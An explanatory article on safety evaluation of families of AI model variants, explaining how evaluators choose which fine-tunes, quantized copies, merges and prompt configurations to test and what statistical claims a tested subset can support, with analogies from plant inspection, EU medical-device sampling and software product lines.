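# Representative sampling and extrapolation in safety evaluation of families of AI model variants

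## What is a family of model variants, and why is only part of it tested?

A language model consists of weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Most models soon exist in many versions. The developer publishes several sizes and later updates. Outsiders train the weights further, compress them, mix them with the weights of other models, or run them with their own instructions and tools. A safety evaluation measures how dangerous one version is, such as whether it can help someone attack a computer network and whether it will when asked. A thorough evaluation costs too much to repeat for every version, so evaluators test some and use the results to infer how dangerous the rest are.

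Inspectors of manufactured goods have also long relied on samples, opening a few boxes from each shipment. The comparison is limited because the boxes are meant to be identical, while model variants are deliberately made different.

### How variants arise

A *variant* is a model's weights together with the prompt, tools and settings it runs with. The definition includes the prompt, tools and settings because nobody uses weights by themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) scored 14 small models under one shared system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). They warned that their figures do not estimate how each model behaves under its own usual template. They tested 14 variants, but the same 14 sets of weights could have produced many more.

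Some variants come straight from the developer, who may train a model at 2, 8 and 30 billion parameters (individual weights) and publish more than one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights at one point in training) at each size. Developers often include such choices in a release's name. For example, Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8 appears among Qwen's *Collections* on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. By the usual convention, this is a model from Alibaba's Qwen group that has 35 billion parameters, uses about 3 billion of them for each piece of text, and stores its parameters as 8-bit numbers.

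Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Other methods need less computation because they freeze the original weights and train a small addition. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them. LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix W, so the variant uses W + BA. IA3 learns three vectors that scale signals inside the network. Prompt-tuning leaves the network unchanged and learns a string of artificial tokens to place before the user's input. P-tuning is a more elaborate form of the same idea. LoRA is by far the most common, accounting for about 48,000 of the roughly 50,000 models with such additions that Taraghi and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

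Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is little enough for an ordinary laptop. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and the model being trained may start from unrelated weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models.

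Other variants need no training. An operator can create one by writing a new system prompt, giving the model a web browser, or placing it in a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and memory and runs the model through a loop of steps. Changing a setting also creates a variant. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Because every edit to a prompt creates another variant, their number has no natural limit, and an evaluator has to decide which edits are worth counting.

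### Families and lineages

A *family* is a set of variants that share an origin, usually one parent model or one developer's training recipe. Modifying a *parent* model produces a *derived model*, and a variant's *lineage* is its recorded chain of parents.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced lineages across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, the tree for IBM's language model Granite 3.1 held 147 models over five generations. The base model had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. A merged model has at least two parents, so a lineage that includes one is a network rather than a tree.

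They also compared the models' metadata, the short record of each model's license, language, task and other details. Members of a family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. This suggests that people who fine-tune a model tend to change it in similar ways, and that the parent may not be the most typical member of its family. Because metadata are not behaviour, the finding doesn't directly show anything about safety.

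Tracing a model's lineage depends on what its developers recorded. Hugging Face enforces no standard format for a model's description page, as Taraghi and colleagues point out, and the page may omit the parent, the dataset or the method. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that the site has no single flag for quantized models, so the researchers searched names and tags for terms like "gguf" and "4bit". Still, Podstawski (2026) found in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* that reading the derived model's page identified the parent nearly as well as the best published method of its kind. But Laufer and colleagues found that pages get shorter down a lineage, with a parent's page on average about twice as long as its child's.

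The size of a family therefore depends on who is counting. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure as over 300,000. Growth explains part of the spread, but the two March figures describe the same site at the same time and differ only in which models they include.

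### An invented family of 200, and what it would cost to test

As a smaller example, suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model called Larch, and a year later an evaluator can list 200 variants of it.

| Origin | Variants |
|---|---|
| Developer's releases: three sizes, four checkpoints of each | 12 |
| Fine-tunes by outsiders | 80 |
| Quantized copies | 60 |
| Models distilled from Larch | 8 |
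| Merges with at least one Larch parent | 10 |
| Weights already listed above, run with another prompt, toolset or settings | 30 |
| Total | 200 |

The evaluator can pay for 20 full evaluations. The 20 variants that receive them are the *tested subset*. Any conclusion about the other 180 is *extrapolation*, an inference from the tested subset to untested variants.

Larch is small compared with real families. In a census of text-generation models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Han and Takahashi picked out four with many descendants: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from DeepSeek. In January 2026 these four had a total of 2,688 tagged fine-tunes and adapters (small add-on sets of weights, such as those LoRA produces). That total excludes quantized copies and merges. For Llama-3.2-1B alone, the site listed another 230 quantized copies and 25 merges.

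In a serious evaluation, specialists have to design tasks, find prompts and tools that bring out what the model can do, run it many times and read its output. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days as an indication of adequate time. At that pace, one team testing Larch's variants one at a time would need 4,000 business days, or about sixteen years. The 2,688 derivatives in the census would take it more than two centuries. These figures overestimate the time needed, because a team can reuse its tasks and several teams can work in parallel, but no plausible saving would make it practical to test every variant.

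Automated benchmarks, which give a model a fixed list of questions and grade the answers by machine, take far fewer resources, but computing power still limits what they can cover. Taraghi and colleagues benchmarked 235 conversational fine-tunes and 96 coding ones, but only from parent models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, because their shared university processors could not have handled much larger models in a reasonable time.

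### Capability, propensity and safeguard

Suppose a tester asks a company's Larch service for code that breaks into a server and gets none. The model may be unable to write it, which is a matter of *capability*, what a model can do. Or the model may be able to write it but decline, which is a matter of *propensity*, what a model tends to do. One common measure of propensity is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The company may also run a filter that stopped the request before the model received it. Such a filter is a *safeguard*, something added to stop harmful use.

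The distinction matters because a good result on one reveals little about the others. A model can refuse 99% of requests and still have expert knowledge of the forbidden subject, or fail a capability test despite being willing to help. A single score can also mislead graders, since a model that refuses everything looks perfect on a list of harmful requests. Han and Takahashi guard against this by separately scoring compliance with harmful requests, help with cyber misuse, refusal of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning.

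The kind of result matters even more for extrapolation, because each kind needs its own argument to get from one variant to another. Capability depends heavily on a model's size and its long initial training. If the 30-billion-parameter Larch cannot write the code, there is at least a reason to expect that its 2-billion-parameter sibling cannot either. Propensity depends heavily on the prompt and on a comparatively short final stage of training, and outsiders can easily change both. The argument from size does not help with propensity, so the smaller sibling may well be less capable of harm but more likely to attempt it. A filter on a company's servers is not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads Larch gets it without the filter. A test of the service with its filter on therefore supports a conclusion about other variants behind the same filter, but hardly any about a copy on a private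 machine.

### Four claims that sound alike

"The Larch family is safe" could mean several very different things. Suppose that 196 of the 200 variants comply with 1% of harmful requests and the other four comply with 90%, and that the evaluator calls a variant unsafe if it complies with more than 10%.

- No variant is unsafe. This is false, since four are.
- At most 5% of variants are unsafe. This is true; the actual share is 4 in 200, or 2%.
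- The average variant is safe. This is true as well. The mean compliance rate is (196 × 1% + 4 × 90%) / 200, which is 2.78%.
- The variants people actually use are safe. The figures so far do not settle this.

To calculate the family's compliance rate as people use it, the evaluator needs each variant's share of use. If variant *i* has share *wᵢ* and complies at rate *cᵢ*, the family's rate is the sum of *wᵢcᵢ* over all variants. If the four unsafe variants account for 30% of all use, the rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 1%, or 27.7%, which is ten times the plain average. If they account for 0.1% of use, the rate is about 1.1%.

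The claim an evaluator needs depends on the danger. A company worried about what its ordinary customers will encounter should weight variants by use. But someone who wants to do harm can look for the worst variant in the family and needs only one, so an evaluator concerned about such people needs the claim that no variant is unsafe. That claim is by far the hardest to support from a tested subset.

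Use is very uneven. Hugging Face reports that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of those on the site, receive 49.6% of all downloads, while roughly half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. A random draw from the full list would mostly pick models that hardly anyone runs. An evaluator also cannot assume that the popular variant is the official one. *Darwin Family*, a 2026 paper on a group of merged models, reports about 33,000 downloads of the official releases up to April of that year and about 64,000 of third-party repackaged copies, many of them quantized. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two derivations away from their origin.

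Downloads are a rough measure of use. They count requests for files, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* explains, so one person or automated process can generate many of them, and a download does not show that anyone used the model. Claims about the variants people use therefore carry this uncertainty in addition to any left by the safety tests.

### The order of work

Evaluating a model family by testing only some of its members takes six steps, and a mistake in an early step is hard to correct later.

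1. Draw the boundary. The evaluator lists the members and fixes a date for the list. For Larch this means deciding whether the eight distilled models belong, given that their weights may descend from some other parent, and which prompts and toolsets count as separate variants.

2. Choose the tested subset. Chance can do the choosing, or a rule, or judgement. Han and Takahashi kept the 1,298 derivatives whose description pages mentioned certain terms, had a language model grade how well each page documented its subject, and picked varied examples by hand. Of their final 14, eleven were derivatives by outsiders, about 0.4% of the 2,688. They say openly that the selection leans towards well-documented models and is not a uniform random sample.

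3. Test. Every member of the subset should face the same tasks under stated conditions, and the evaluator should set the threshold for "unsafe" before seeing any results. A threshold chosen afterwards can make almost any family pass.

4. Infer. Here the evaluator says which of the four claims the results support, whether it concerns capability, propensity or a safeguard, and what has to be true of the 180 untested variants for the inference to hold.

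5. Rank the rest. Some untested variants look more worrying than others, because of their lineage, the data behind their fine-tuning, or their result on a *screen*, a cheap check that decides which variants get the full evaluation. Any money left over goes to the top of that ranking.

6. Check. The evaluator fully tests a few variants whose behaviour the inference has already predicted, and compares. The list itself needs checking too. Repositories based on Qwen appeared at a rate of 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the report that Constellation Research quotes, so a complete list of that family would have been missing some 6,000 members a month later.

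## What can a random sample prove about the variants left untested?

Suppose the evaluator of the Larch family randomly selects some of its 200 variants and gives each the full safety evaluation, and all of them pass. Assume for now that the evaluation never errs. The strength of this result as evidence about the untested variants depends on how likely a sample of that size is to miss every unsafe variant.

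### The chance of missing every unsafe variant

Let N be the number of variants in the family, K the number that are unsafe, and n the number the evaluator tests. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n variants out of N, and C(N − K, n) of those choices contain only safe ones. A random draw makes every choice equally likely, so the chance of missing all K unsafe variants is

C(N − K, n) / C(N, n).

This is a hypergeometric probability. Plant inspectors use it to set sample sizes for small shipments, following the International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008).

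If only one variant is unsafe, the fraction reduces to (N − n)/N, the share of the family that remains untested. After 20 tests of Larch, that share is 180/200, so a random sample would miss the unsafe variant nine times in ten. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, the evaluator would have to test 190 variants.

A weaker claim requires far fewer tests. To show that at most 10 variants are unsafe, the evaluator has to rule out 11 or more. After 47 tests, 153 variants remain untested, and the chance that all 11 unsafe variants are among them is 153/200 × 152/199 × … × 143/190, or 4.8%. After 46 tests it is still 5.2%. A miss is even less likely if more than 11 are unsafe, so 47 clean tests rule out those cases as well.

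The same calculation gives the number of clean tests that other claims about Larch need at 95% confidence.

| Claim about the 200 variants | Tests needed, with no failure |
|---|---|
| None is unsafe | 190 |
| At most 1 is unsafe (0.5%) | 155 |
| At most 4 are unsafe (2%) | 90 |
| At most 10 are unsafe (5%) | 47 |
| At most 20 are unsafe (10%) | 26 |
| At most 26 are unsafe (13%) | 20 |

A random sample can therefore support a claim about the share of unsafe variants, but rarely a claim about all of them. Similarly, guidance from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO) states that sampling can prove that a pest infestation is below a stated level, but not that the pest is absent. The Larch evaluator can run 20 tests, which is enough only for the last row. If four of the variants are unsafe, a random sample of 20 has a 65% chance of missing all four.

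As a family grows, showing that no variant is unsafe takes many more tests, while showing that at most 5% are unsafe takes only a few more. For a family of 2,688, the number of derivatives in Han and Takahashi's census, the 5% claim takes 58 clean tests, only 11 more than for Larch, and the claim that none is unsafe takes 2,554.

The 95% figure means that if 11 or more Larch variants were unsafe, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 47 would contain no unsafe variants. The probability that at most 10 are unsafe is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before testing.

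If the test plan allows one unsafe variant in the sample, supporting the claim that at most 10 variants in the family are unsafe takes 72 tests instead of 47. The evaluator has to choose between the two plans before testing. Starting with 47 tests and extending to 72 only after a failure gives the family two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly accepting it above 7%.

A claim about the whole family also supports only weak claims about its parts. A random sample of 47 variants from Larch includes about 14 of the 60 quantized copies. If all 14 pass, that shows only that at most 10 of the 60, or 17%, are unsafe. The sample includes about two of the eight distilled models. *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem for shipments that combine different plant products.

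### The rule of three

In a very large family, removing one variant hardly changes the share that is unsafe. If that share is p, each test has a chance of about 1 − p of finding a safe variant, and the chance that all n tests do is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, the unsafe share is below 3/n with 95% confidence after n clean tests. The limit is 5% after 60 clean tests and 1% after 300. The rule is slightly pessimistic for Larch. It gives a limit of 6.4% after 47 clean tests, instead of 5%, because it doesn't account for those tests having cleared nearly a quarter of the family.

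*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If nobody in a trial of 1,500 patients suffers a given side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to the prompts in a safety test. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This limit applies to the behaviour of one variant, not to the share of variants that are unsafe. If an evaluator puts 500 prompts to each of 47 variants and gets no harmful answer, the 23,500 answers do not show that fewer than 3 in 23,500 variants are unsafe, because the sample size for a claim about variants is still 47.

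### Why five related variants count for fewer than five

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains that vets surveying a disease usually pick some herds and test several cows in each, which saves travel compared with drawing cows one at a time from a whole country. An evaluator facing a family with hundreds of lineages might likewise pick ten lineages and test five variants from each, since variants with a common parent can often share a test set-up. But variants in one lineage tend to resemble each other, as cows in one herd do, so the fifth test in a lineage adds less information than the first.

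To see how much less, let σ² be the variance of a single result and r the correlation between two results from the same lineage. The sum of m results from that lineage has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

Independent results would give σ²/m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of tests by it gives the effective sample size. With five variants per lineage and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 50 tests are then equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of 18% on the unsafe share instead of 6%. Kaur warns that using an effective sample size this way is only a first approximation. Modeling the correlation directly is more exact.

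Suppose, in the extreme case of r = 1, that 10% of lineages are unsafe throughout and the rest are entirely safe. A random sample of ten lineages has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no unsafe ones, however many variants the evaluator tests in each. Fifty variants drawn individually from a very large family would have about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of including no unsafe ones.

Extra tests in the same lineages add little information. With r = 0.5, raising the number of tests per lineage from 5 to 20 increases the total from 50 to 200, but the effective sample size only from 17 to 19. Stevenson gives the example of a survey of donated cooking stoves that visits all 75 or so households in each chosen village. With r = 0.2, the survey needs 96 villages, or about 7,200 households, to match the precision of about 450 independently chosen households.

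The value r = 0.5 for model lineages is an assumption. In veterinary work, Stevenson gives 0 to 0.05 as typical for non-communicable diseases and describes values above 0.4 as uncommon. Model lineages might well exceed 0.4, because a fine-tune starts from its parent's weights, but an evaluator would have to estimate r from test results, and ten lineages are few for that. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard corrections. It reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, significance tests designed to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

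The design effect comes from how the evaluator draws the sample. If the evaluator draws individual variants at random from a complete list, every set of n variants is equally likely, so the hypergeometric result holds exactly, however closely the variants are related. Relatedness does matter when the evaluator extrapolates to variants not on the list.

### Errors within a single variant's test

A real evaluation sometimes passes an unsafe variant. If it catches unsafe variants only 80% of the time, showing that at most 10 Larch variants are unsafe takes 59 clean tests instead of 47. The evaluator can no longer show that none is unsafe, because a single unsafe variant would have a 20% chance of passing even if the evaluator tested all 200.

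Such misses happen partly because a test uses a limited number of prompts. Suppose the threshold for "unsafe" is again 10% compliance and one variant's true rate is 12%. On 100 prompts, it scores 10% or lower about a third of the time. On 1,000 prompts, it does so about 3% of the time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unlisted set. A measured rate s on n prompts then has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n). For a compliance rate of 5% on 400 prompts, this is 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. The formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If no answers are harmful, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the rate were known exactly, so the rule of three or the exact calculation behind it is a better choice. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars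 based on the central limit theorem (CLT), as these are, for tests with fewer than a few hundred prompts.

Prompts can be related too. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the prompts give only as much information as an independent set 29% of the size.

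The grader makes mistakes as well, and it is usually another language model. Let θ be the true rate of harmful answers, q₁ the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and q₀ the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. The grader will report a rate of

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

With θ = 2%, q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 95%, the reported rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Most of the flagged answers are harmless, because harmless answers far outnumber harmful ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ on a set of answers whose correct labels are known, then solving the equation for θ.

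This correction can go wrong when an evaluator applies one pair of estimates to a whole family. Suppose a second variant also has a true rate of 2%, but the grader passes 99% of its harmless answers because of their style. The grader then flags 2.8% of the variant's answers, and a correction based on the first variant's figures gives a rate below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this danger in comparisons between models. To compare variants fairly, an evaluator should check the grader against hand-labelled answers from several of them, including some with an unusual style.

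A variant may also answer the same prompt differently between runs, because its random choice of words depends on a starting number called the seed. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts at 20 settings (four temperatures with five seeds each). A grading model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 settings.

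That range overstates the disagreement within one variant. Temperature is one of a variant's settings, so a model run at four temperatures is four variants. When Larsen held temperature fixed and changed only the seed, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. Many flips also involved the middle category, partial help. Counting it as refusal cut the share of prompts that changed label across all 20 settings, averaged over the four models, from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some flips came from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but the grader labelled the answers to nine of them inconsistently. With Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for one of 643 such prompts, which is direct evidence that a grader's errors can differ between models.

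Flips like these probably distort a variant's overall compliance rate less than they distort the verdict on a single prompt, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel over hundreds of prompts. They matter more when the danger is a determined attacker, who can ask again. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total. For these, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was two. All four models were fairly small and the requests were direct, so the results may differ for larger models or disguised requests.

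Running each prompt several times reduces this randomness but not the error from the choice of prompts. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run of every question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds in total. Adding questions would reduce both sources of error. Many runs are useful for estimating how often one particular prompt succeeds. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that such estimates settle after about 20 to 50 runs.

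Evaluators who repeat prompts also have to state whether the final count refers to prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many of them were harmful. Users receive individual answers, but readers can calculate only the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful.

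### When the draw is not random

All the limits on the unsafe share depend on the assumption that every variant on the list had a known chance of selection. Convenience samples, which take whatever is easiest to obtain, break that assumption, and the IPPC plant-health standard lists them among its non-statistical methods. For instance, Han and Takahashi's filter on description pages left 1,390 of the 2,688 derivatives with no chance of selection. If every unsafe variant were among those 1,390, a sample of any size from the rest would contain no unsafe variants.

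Kaur makes the same argument about prompts. Finding no harm on one set of prompts does not limit the rate of harm on another set unless something links the two. Likewise, an evaluator with a convenience sample of variants needs a reason to think that the untested variants resemble the tested ones. There may be a good reason, but the evaluator has to argue for it separately, however large the sample is.

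A similar problem arises when a family keeps growing. Suppose 47 clean tests have shown that at most 10 of Larch's 200 variants are unsafe, and outsiders then publish 50 more. The new variants had no chance of selection, so all 50 could be unsafe. The evaluator can now say only that at most 60 of the 250 variants are unsafe, or 24%. To lower that limit, the evaluator can sample the new variants or assume that they resemble the older ones. That assumption is weakest just after a change such as the release of a tool that makes it easy to remove a model's refusals.

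Weighting the results can correct for unequal chances of selection, provided the evaluator knows those chances. If one variant was half as likely to enter the sample as another, its result counts double. The evaluator can also account for popularity by picking each variant with a probability equal to its share of use and allowing repeats. If 47 such draws turn up no unsafe variants, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that less than 6.4% of use goes to unsafe variants. A popular variant may be drawn several times but needs only one test, so the 47 draws may require far fewer than 47 evaluations.

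But weighting cannot help with variants that had no chance of selection, because there are no results from them to weight. It can also make an estimate depend mostly on a few tests. If one of 20 tested variants accounts for half of all use and the other 19 share the rest equally, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of four variants. A draw by popularity will almost certainly miss a dangerous variant that few people run. A variant with 0.01% of use has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in those 47 draws.

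## Which variants should be chosen for testing?

A random draw doesn't use what the evaluator already knows. The evaluator of the Larch family knows which variants are quantized, which ones outsiders fine-tuned and which ones have a web browser, and can use this to choose the 20 variants that get a full evaluation. Stratified sampling takes some variants from every group. Coverage sampling picks variants so that every combination of a few features appears in at least one test. Worst-case selection picks the variant the evaluator expects to be most dangerous.

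| Design | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Variants in the same group behave alike | An unusual variant inside a group |
| Coverage | The list of features is complete, and a few features together are enough to cause any fault | A fault that needs more features, or one that is not on the list |
| Worst case | The evaluator can tell which variant is most dangerous | A danger unrelated to the quality used for ranking |

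### Some variants from every group

A random sample can leave out a small group. If the evaluator draws 20 of Larch's 200 variants at random, the sample has a 42% chance of containing none of the eight distilled models and a 34% chance of containing none of the ten merges. To prevent this, the evaluator can divide the family into groups, known as strata, and draw at random from each one.

The evaluator then has to decide how many tests each group gets. Dividing the 20 tests in proportion to group size would give eight to the fine-tunes, six to the quantized copies, three to the variants with a changed prompt, toolset or settings, and one each to the developer's releases, the distilled models and the merges. An equal split would give each group about three.

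Suppose that 20 of the 80 fine-tunes are unsafe and every other variant is safe. A simple random sample of 20 variants misses all the unsafe ones 11% of the time, and the proportional plan misses them all 9% of the time. The equal split includes only three fine-tunes, so it misses them all 42% of the time, but the evaluator learns more about the small groups.

You can't infer much about a group from a few tests unless the models in it behave alike. "Fine-tunes" is a poor group because it could include both a medical chatbot and a model trained to stop refusing requests. Narrower groups would be more uniform, but each needs at least one test, so 20 tests can cover at most 20 groups.

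### How the European Union samples medical devices

The EU uses strata to approve medical devices. A manufacturer of medium-risk devices needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that national authorities have designated to assess devices. The notified body doesn't read the full technical file of every product. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019), usually cited as MDCG 2019-13, explains how the notified body should choose which files to read.

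Before issuing the certificate, the notified body reviews the file of at least one representative device from each group. A group is a narrow product type for the riskier of the medium-risk classes and a broader category for the others. After that, the notified body reviews at least one file a year, and over the certificate's life of up to five years it should cover 15% of the devices in every group. Team-NB's *Position Paper on the handling of modifications to the device sampling plans* (2022), from an association of notified bodies, gives the minimum as one file per group at the start and one more per group during the cycle.

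The original guidance let notified bodies reduce the 15% to as little as 5%, but only in the first certification cycle. Van Garsse, in *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*, explains that the December 2024 revision removed that restriction. The lower figure now applies until the coordination group publishes a full rewrite.

Within each group, the notified body uses its judgement to choose devices, but it has to consider how novel the technology is, how similar the devices are in design and manufacture, what they are for, and what earlier assessments found. It usually reviews novel devices first. It must record its reasons, and it should not review the same device twice while others remain unreviewed unless incident reports or other information give it reason to. For some products, such as most medium-risk implants and tests that patients perform on themselves, it has to review every file. The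 law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the same sampling rules apply to medical devices that use AI under the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025).

These numbers are too small to prove much about the devices themselves. In a group of 20, a 15% share is three files. Even if the notified body drew the three at random and found nothing wrong, at 95% confidence as many as 11 of the 20 could still have faulty files.

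MedTech Europe's *Sampling under IVDR* (2025), written for manufacturers of diagnostic tests, argues that under the law, the notified body reviews files to find out whether the manufacturer's quality management system works, not to check devices. One file can be good evidence about the system because the same system produced all of them. This reasoning would apply to Larch's 12 official releases, which come from one developer with one set of procedures, but not to the 80 fine-tunes, which outsiders made in many different ways.

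The trade association objects to the fixed quota. Reviewing one file costs a manufacturer €37,853 on average, and a company with a few similar products may pay for the same ones to be reviewed repeatedly. The association calculates that a 15% quota would cost about €18.5 million for class B tests, the lowest-risk class in the scheme, compared with €9.8 million for reviewing every file in class D, the highest-risk class. It would prefer that, after the first cycle, class B files be reviewed only when there is a sign of increased risk.

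The total cost is higher for class B than for class D because the survey counted 3,256 class B tests and only 260 class D tests. Class D costs nearly seven times as much per device on the market, which weakens the cost comparison. The complaint about repeated reviews of near-identical products is stronger, since a second review of a similar file probably adds little.

The European Commission has proposed far fewer reviews. For class B, the notified body would review one device before certification and conduct later reviews only for a specific reason, such as a worrying pattern of incidents. The TÜV Association's *Sampling* argues that this would make systematic assessment impossible and put patients at risk. Reviews triggered by signs of trouble will find some problems only after they have harmed someone. The association, which represents German inspection companies, accepts that the present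 rule burdens small manufacturers unfairly. It suggests wider groups and a sampled share that starts at 15% and then moves between 5% and 15% according to the manufacturer's record. Manufacturers and notified bodies both have money at stake, since manufacturers pay the fees and notified bodies collect them.

### Every pair of features

Software engineers often build many programs from the same code by switching options on and off. They call the set of programs a software product line, and each option a feature. Five features give 32 variants, and each further feature doubles the number.

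In *t-wise* sampling, the engineer picks variants so that every combination of values for any t features appears in at least one of them. With t = 2, called pairwise sampling, the tests include a variant with both of any two features, one with neither, and one with each feature but not the other. The engineer leaves out any combination the program's rules forbid.

The six tests below achieve pairwise coverage for five features that a Larch variant might have. *T-Wise Presence Condition Coverage and Sampling for Configurable Systems* (Krieter, Thüm and colleagues, 2022) uses the same pattern of yeses and noes for five options of BusyBox, a bundle of small Unix programs.

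| Test | Fine-tuned | Quantized | Custom prompt | Web browser | High temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The six tests cover all four combinations of values for each of the ten pairs of features, 40 combinations in total. For example, test 5 has both fine-tuning and the web browser, test 1 has neither, tests 2 and 4 have only the fine-tuning, and tests 3 and 6 have only the browser. Six variants drawn at random from the 32 would miss any given combination 15% of the time.

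Suppose that a variant is unsafe only if it is fine-tuned, has a browser and runs at high temperature. Four of the 32 variants meet all three conditions, but none is in the table, so all six tests pass and repeating them would not reveal the fault. A random draw of six variants would include at least one of the four 58% of the time. Across all three-feature faults, the table does no worse than chance, since it covers 54 of the 80 possible combinations of three values, or 68%. But the combinations it misses are fixed, and the evaluator has no reason to think that it covers the dangerous ones.

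The number of tests needed for pairwise sampling grows slowly with the number of features. Six tests are enough for ten features, or 1,024 variants. In one such design, every feature is off in the first test, and each feature is on in a different set of three of the other five tests. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each feature. Any two sets overlap, so at least one test has both features on. Neither set contains the other, so each feature is also tested without the other.

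Covering larger combinations takes many more tests. In *MulTi-Wise Sampling* (Pett, Thüm and colleagues, 2024), a simplified car with 11 features, some of which exclude each other, needed 7 tests to cover all pairs and 18 to cover all triples. For BusyBox, which has more than 600 features, a sample covering all triples had 196 variants. The paper proposes covering larger combinations only among the features that matter most for safety. An evaluator could cover every triple among tools, fine-tuning and safeguards, and only pairs for everything else.

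Some features can also hide a fault. In one of Krieter and colleagues' examples, a program fails to compile when a debugging option is on and a block-size option is off. A pairwise sample of seven variants included that combination in a variant where a third option had removed the whole section of code, so the error didn't appear. An evaluator could have the same problem when testing a fine-tuned model that has a browser, if a filter blocks every harmful request. The combination of model and browser would count as covered, but the evaluator would learn nothing about how the two behave together.

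### What happened when researchers tested every variant

Pairwise sampling works well if most faults depend on only one or two features. Checking this properly means finding all the faults in a system, which usually takes too much work. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, did this for JHipster, a popular program that generates web applications from a menu of 48 options. They left out some versions, such as those that use Oracle's proprietary database, and built and tested the remaining 26,256. This took 80 computers four nights, after two people had spent four months preparing the test system.

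Of these variants, 9,376 (35.7%) failed. Six faults caused nearly all the failures. Five of them occurred only when two features were combined, and one only when four were. The most common fault, which caused 37% of the failures, appeared whenever a variant combined the MariaDB database with the build tool Gradle, because a template omitted a required component.

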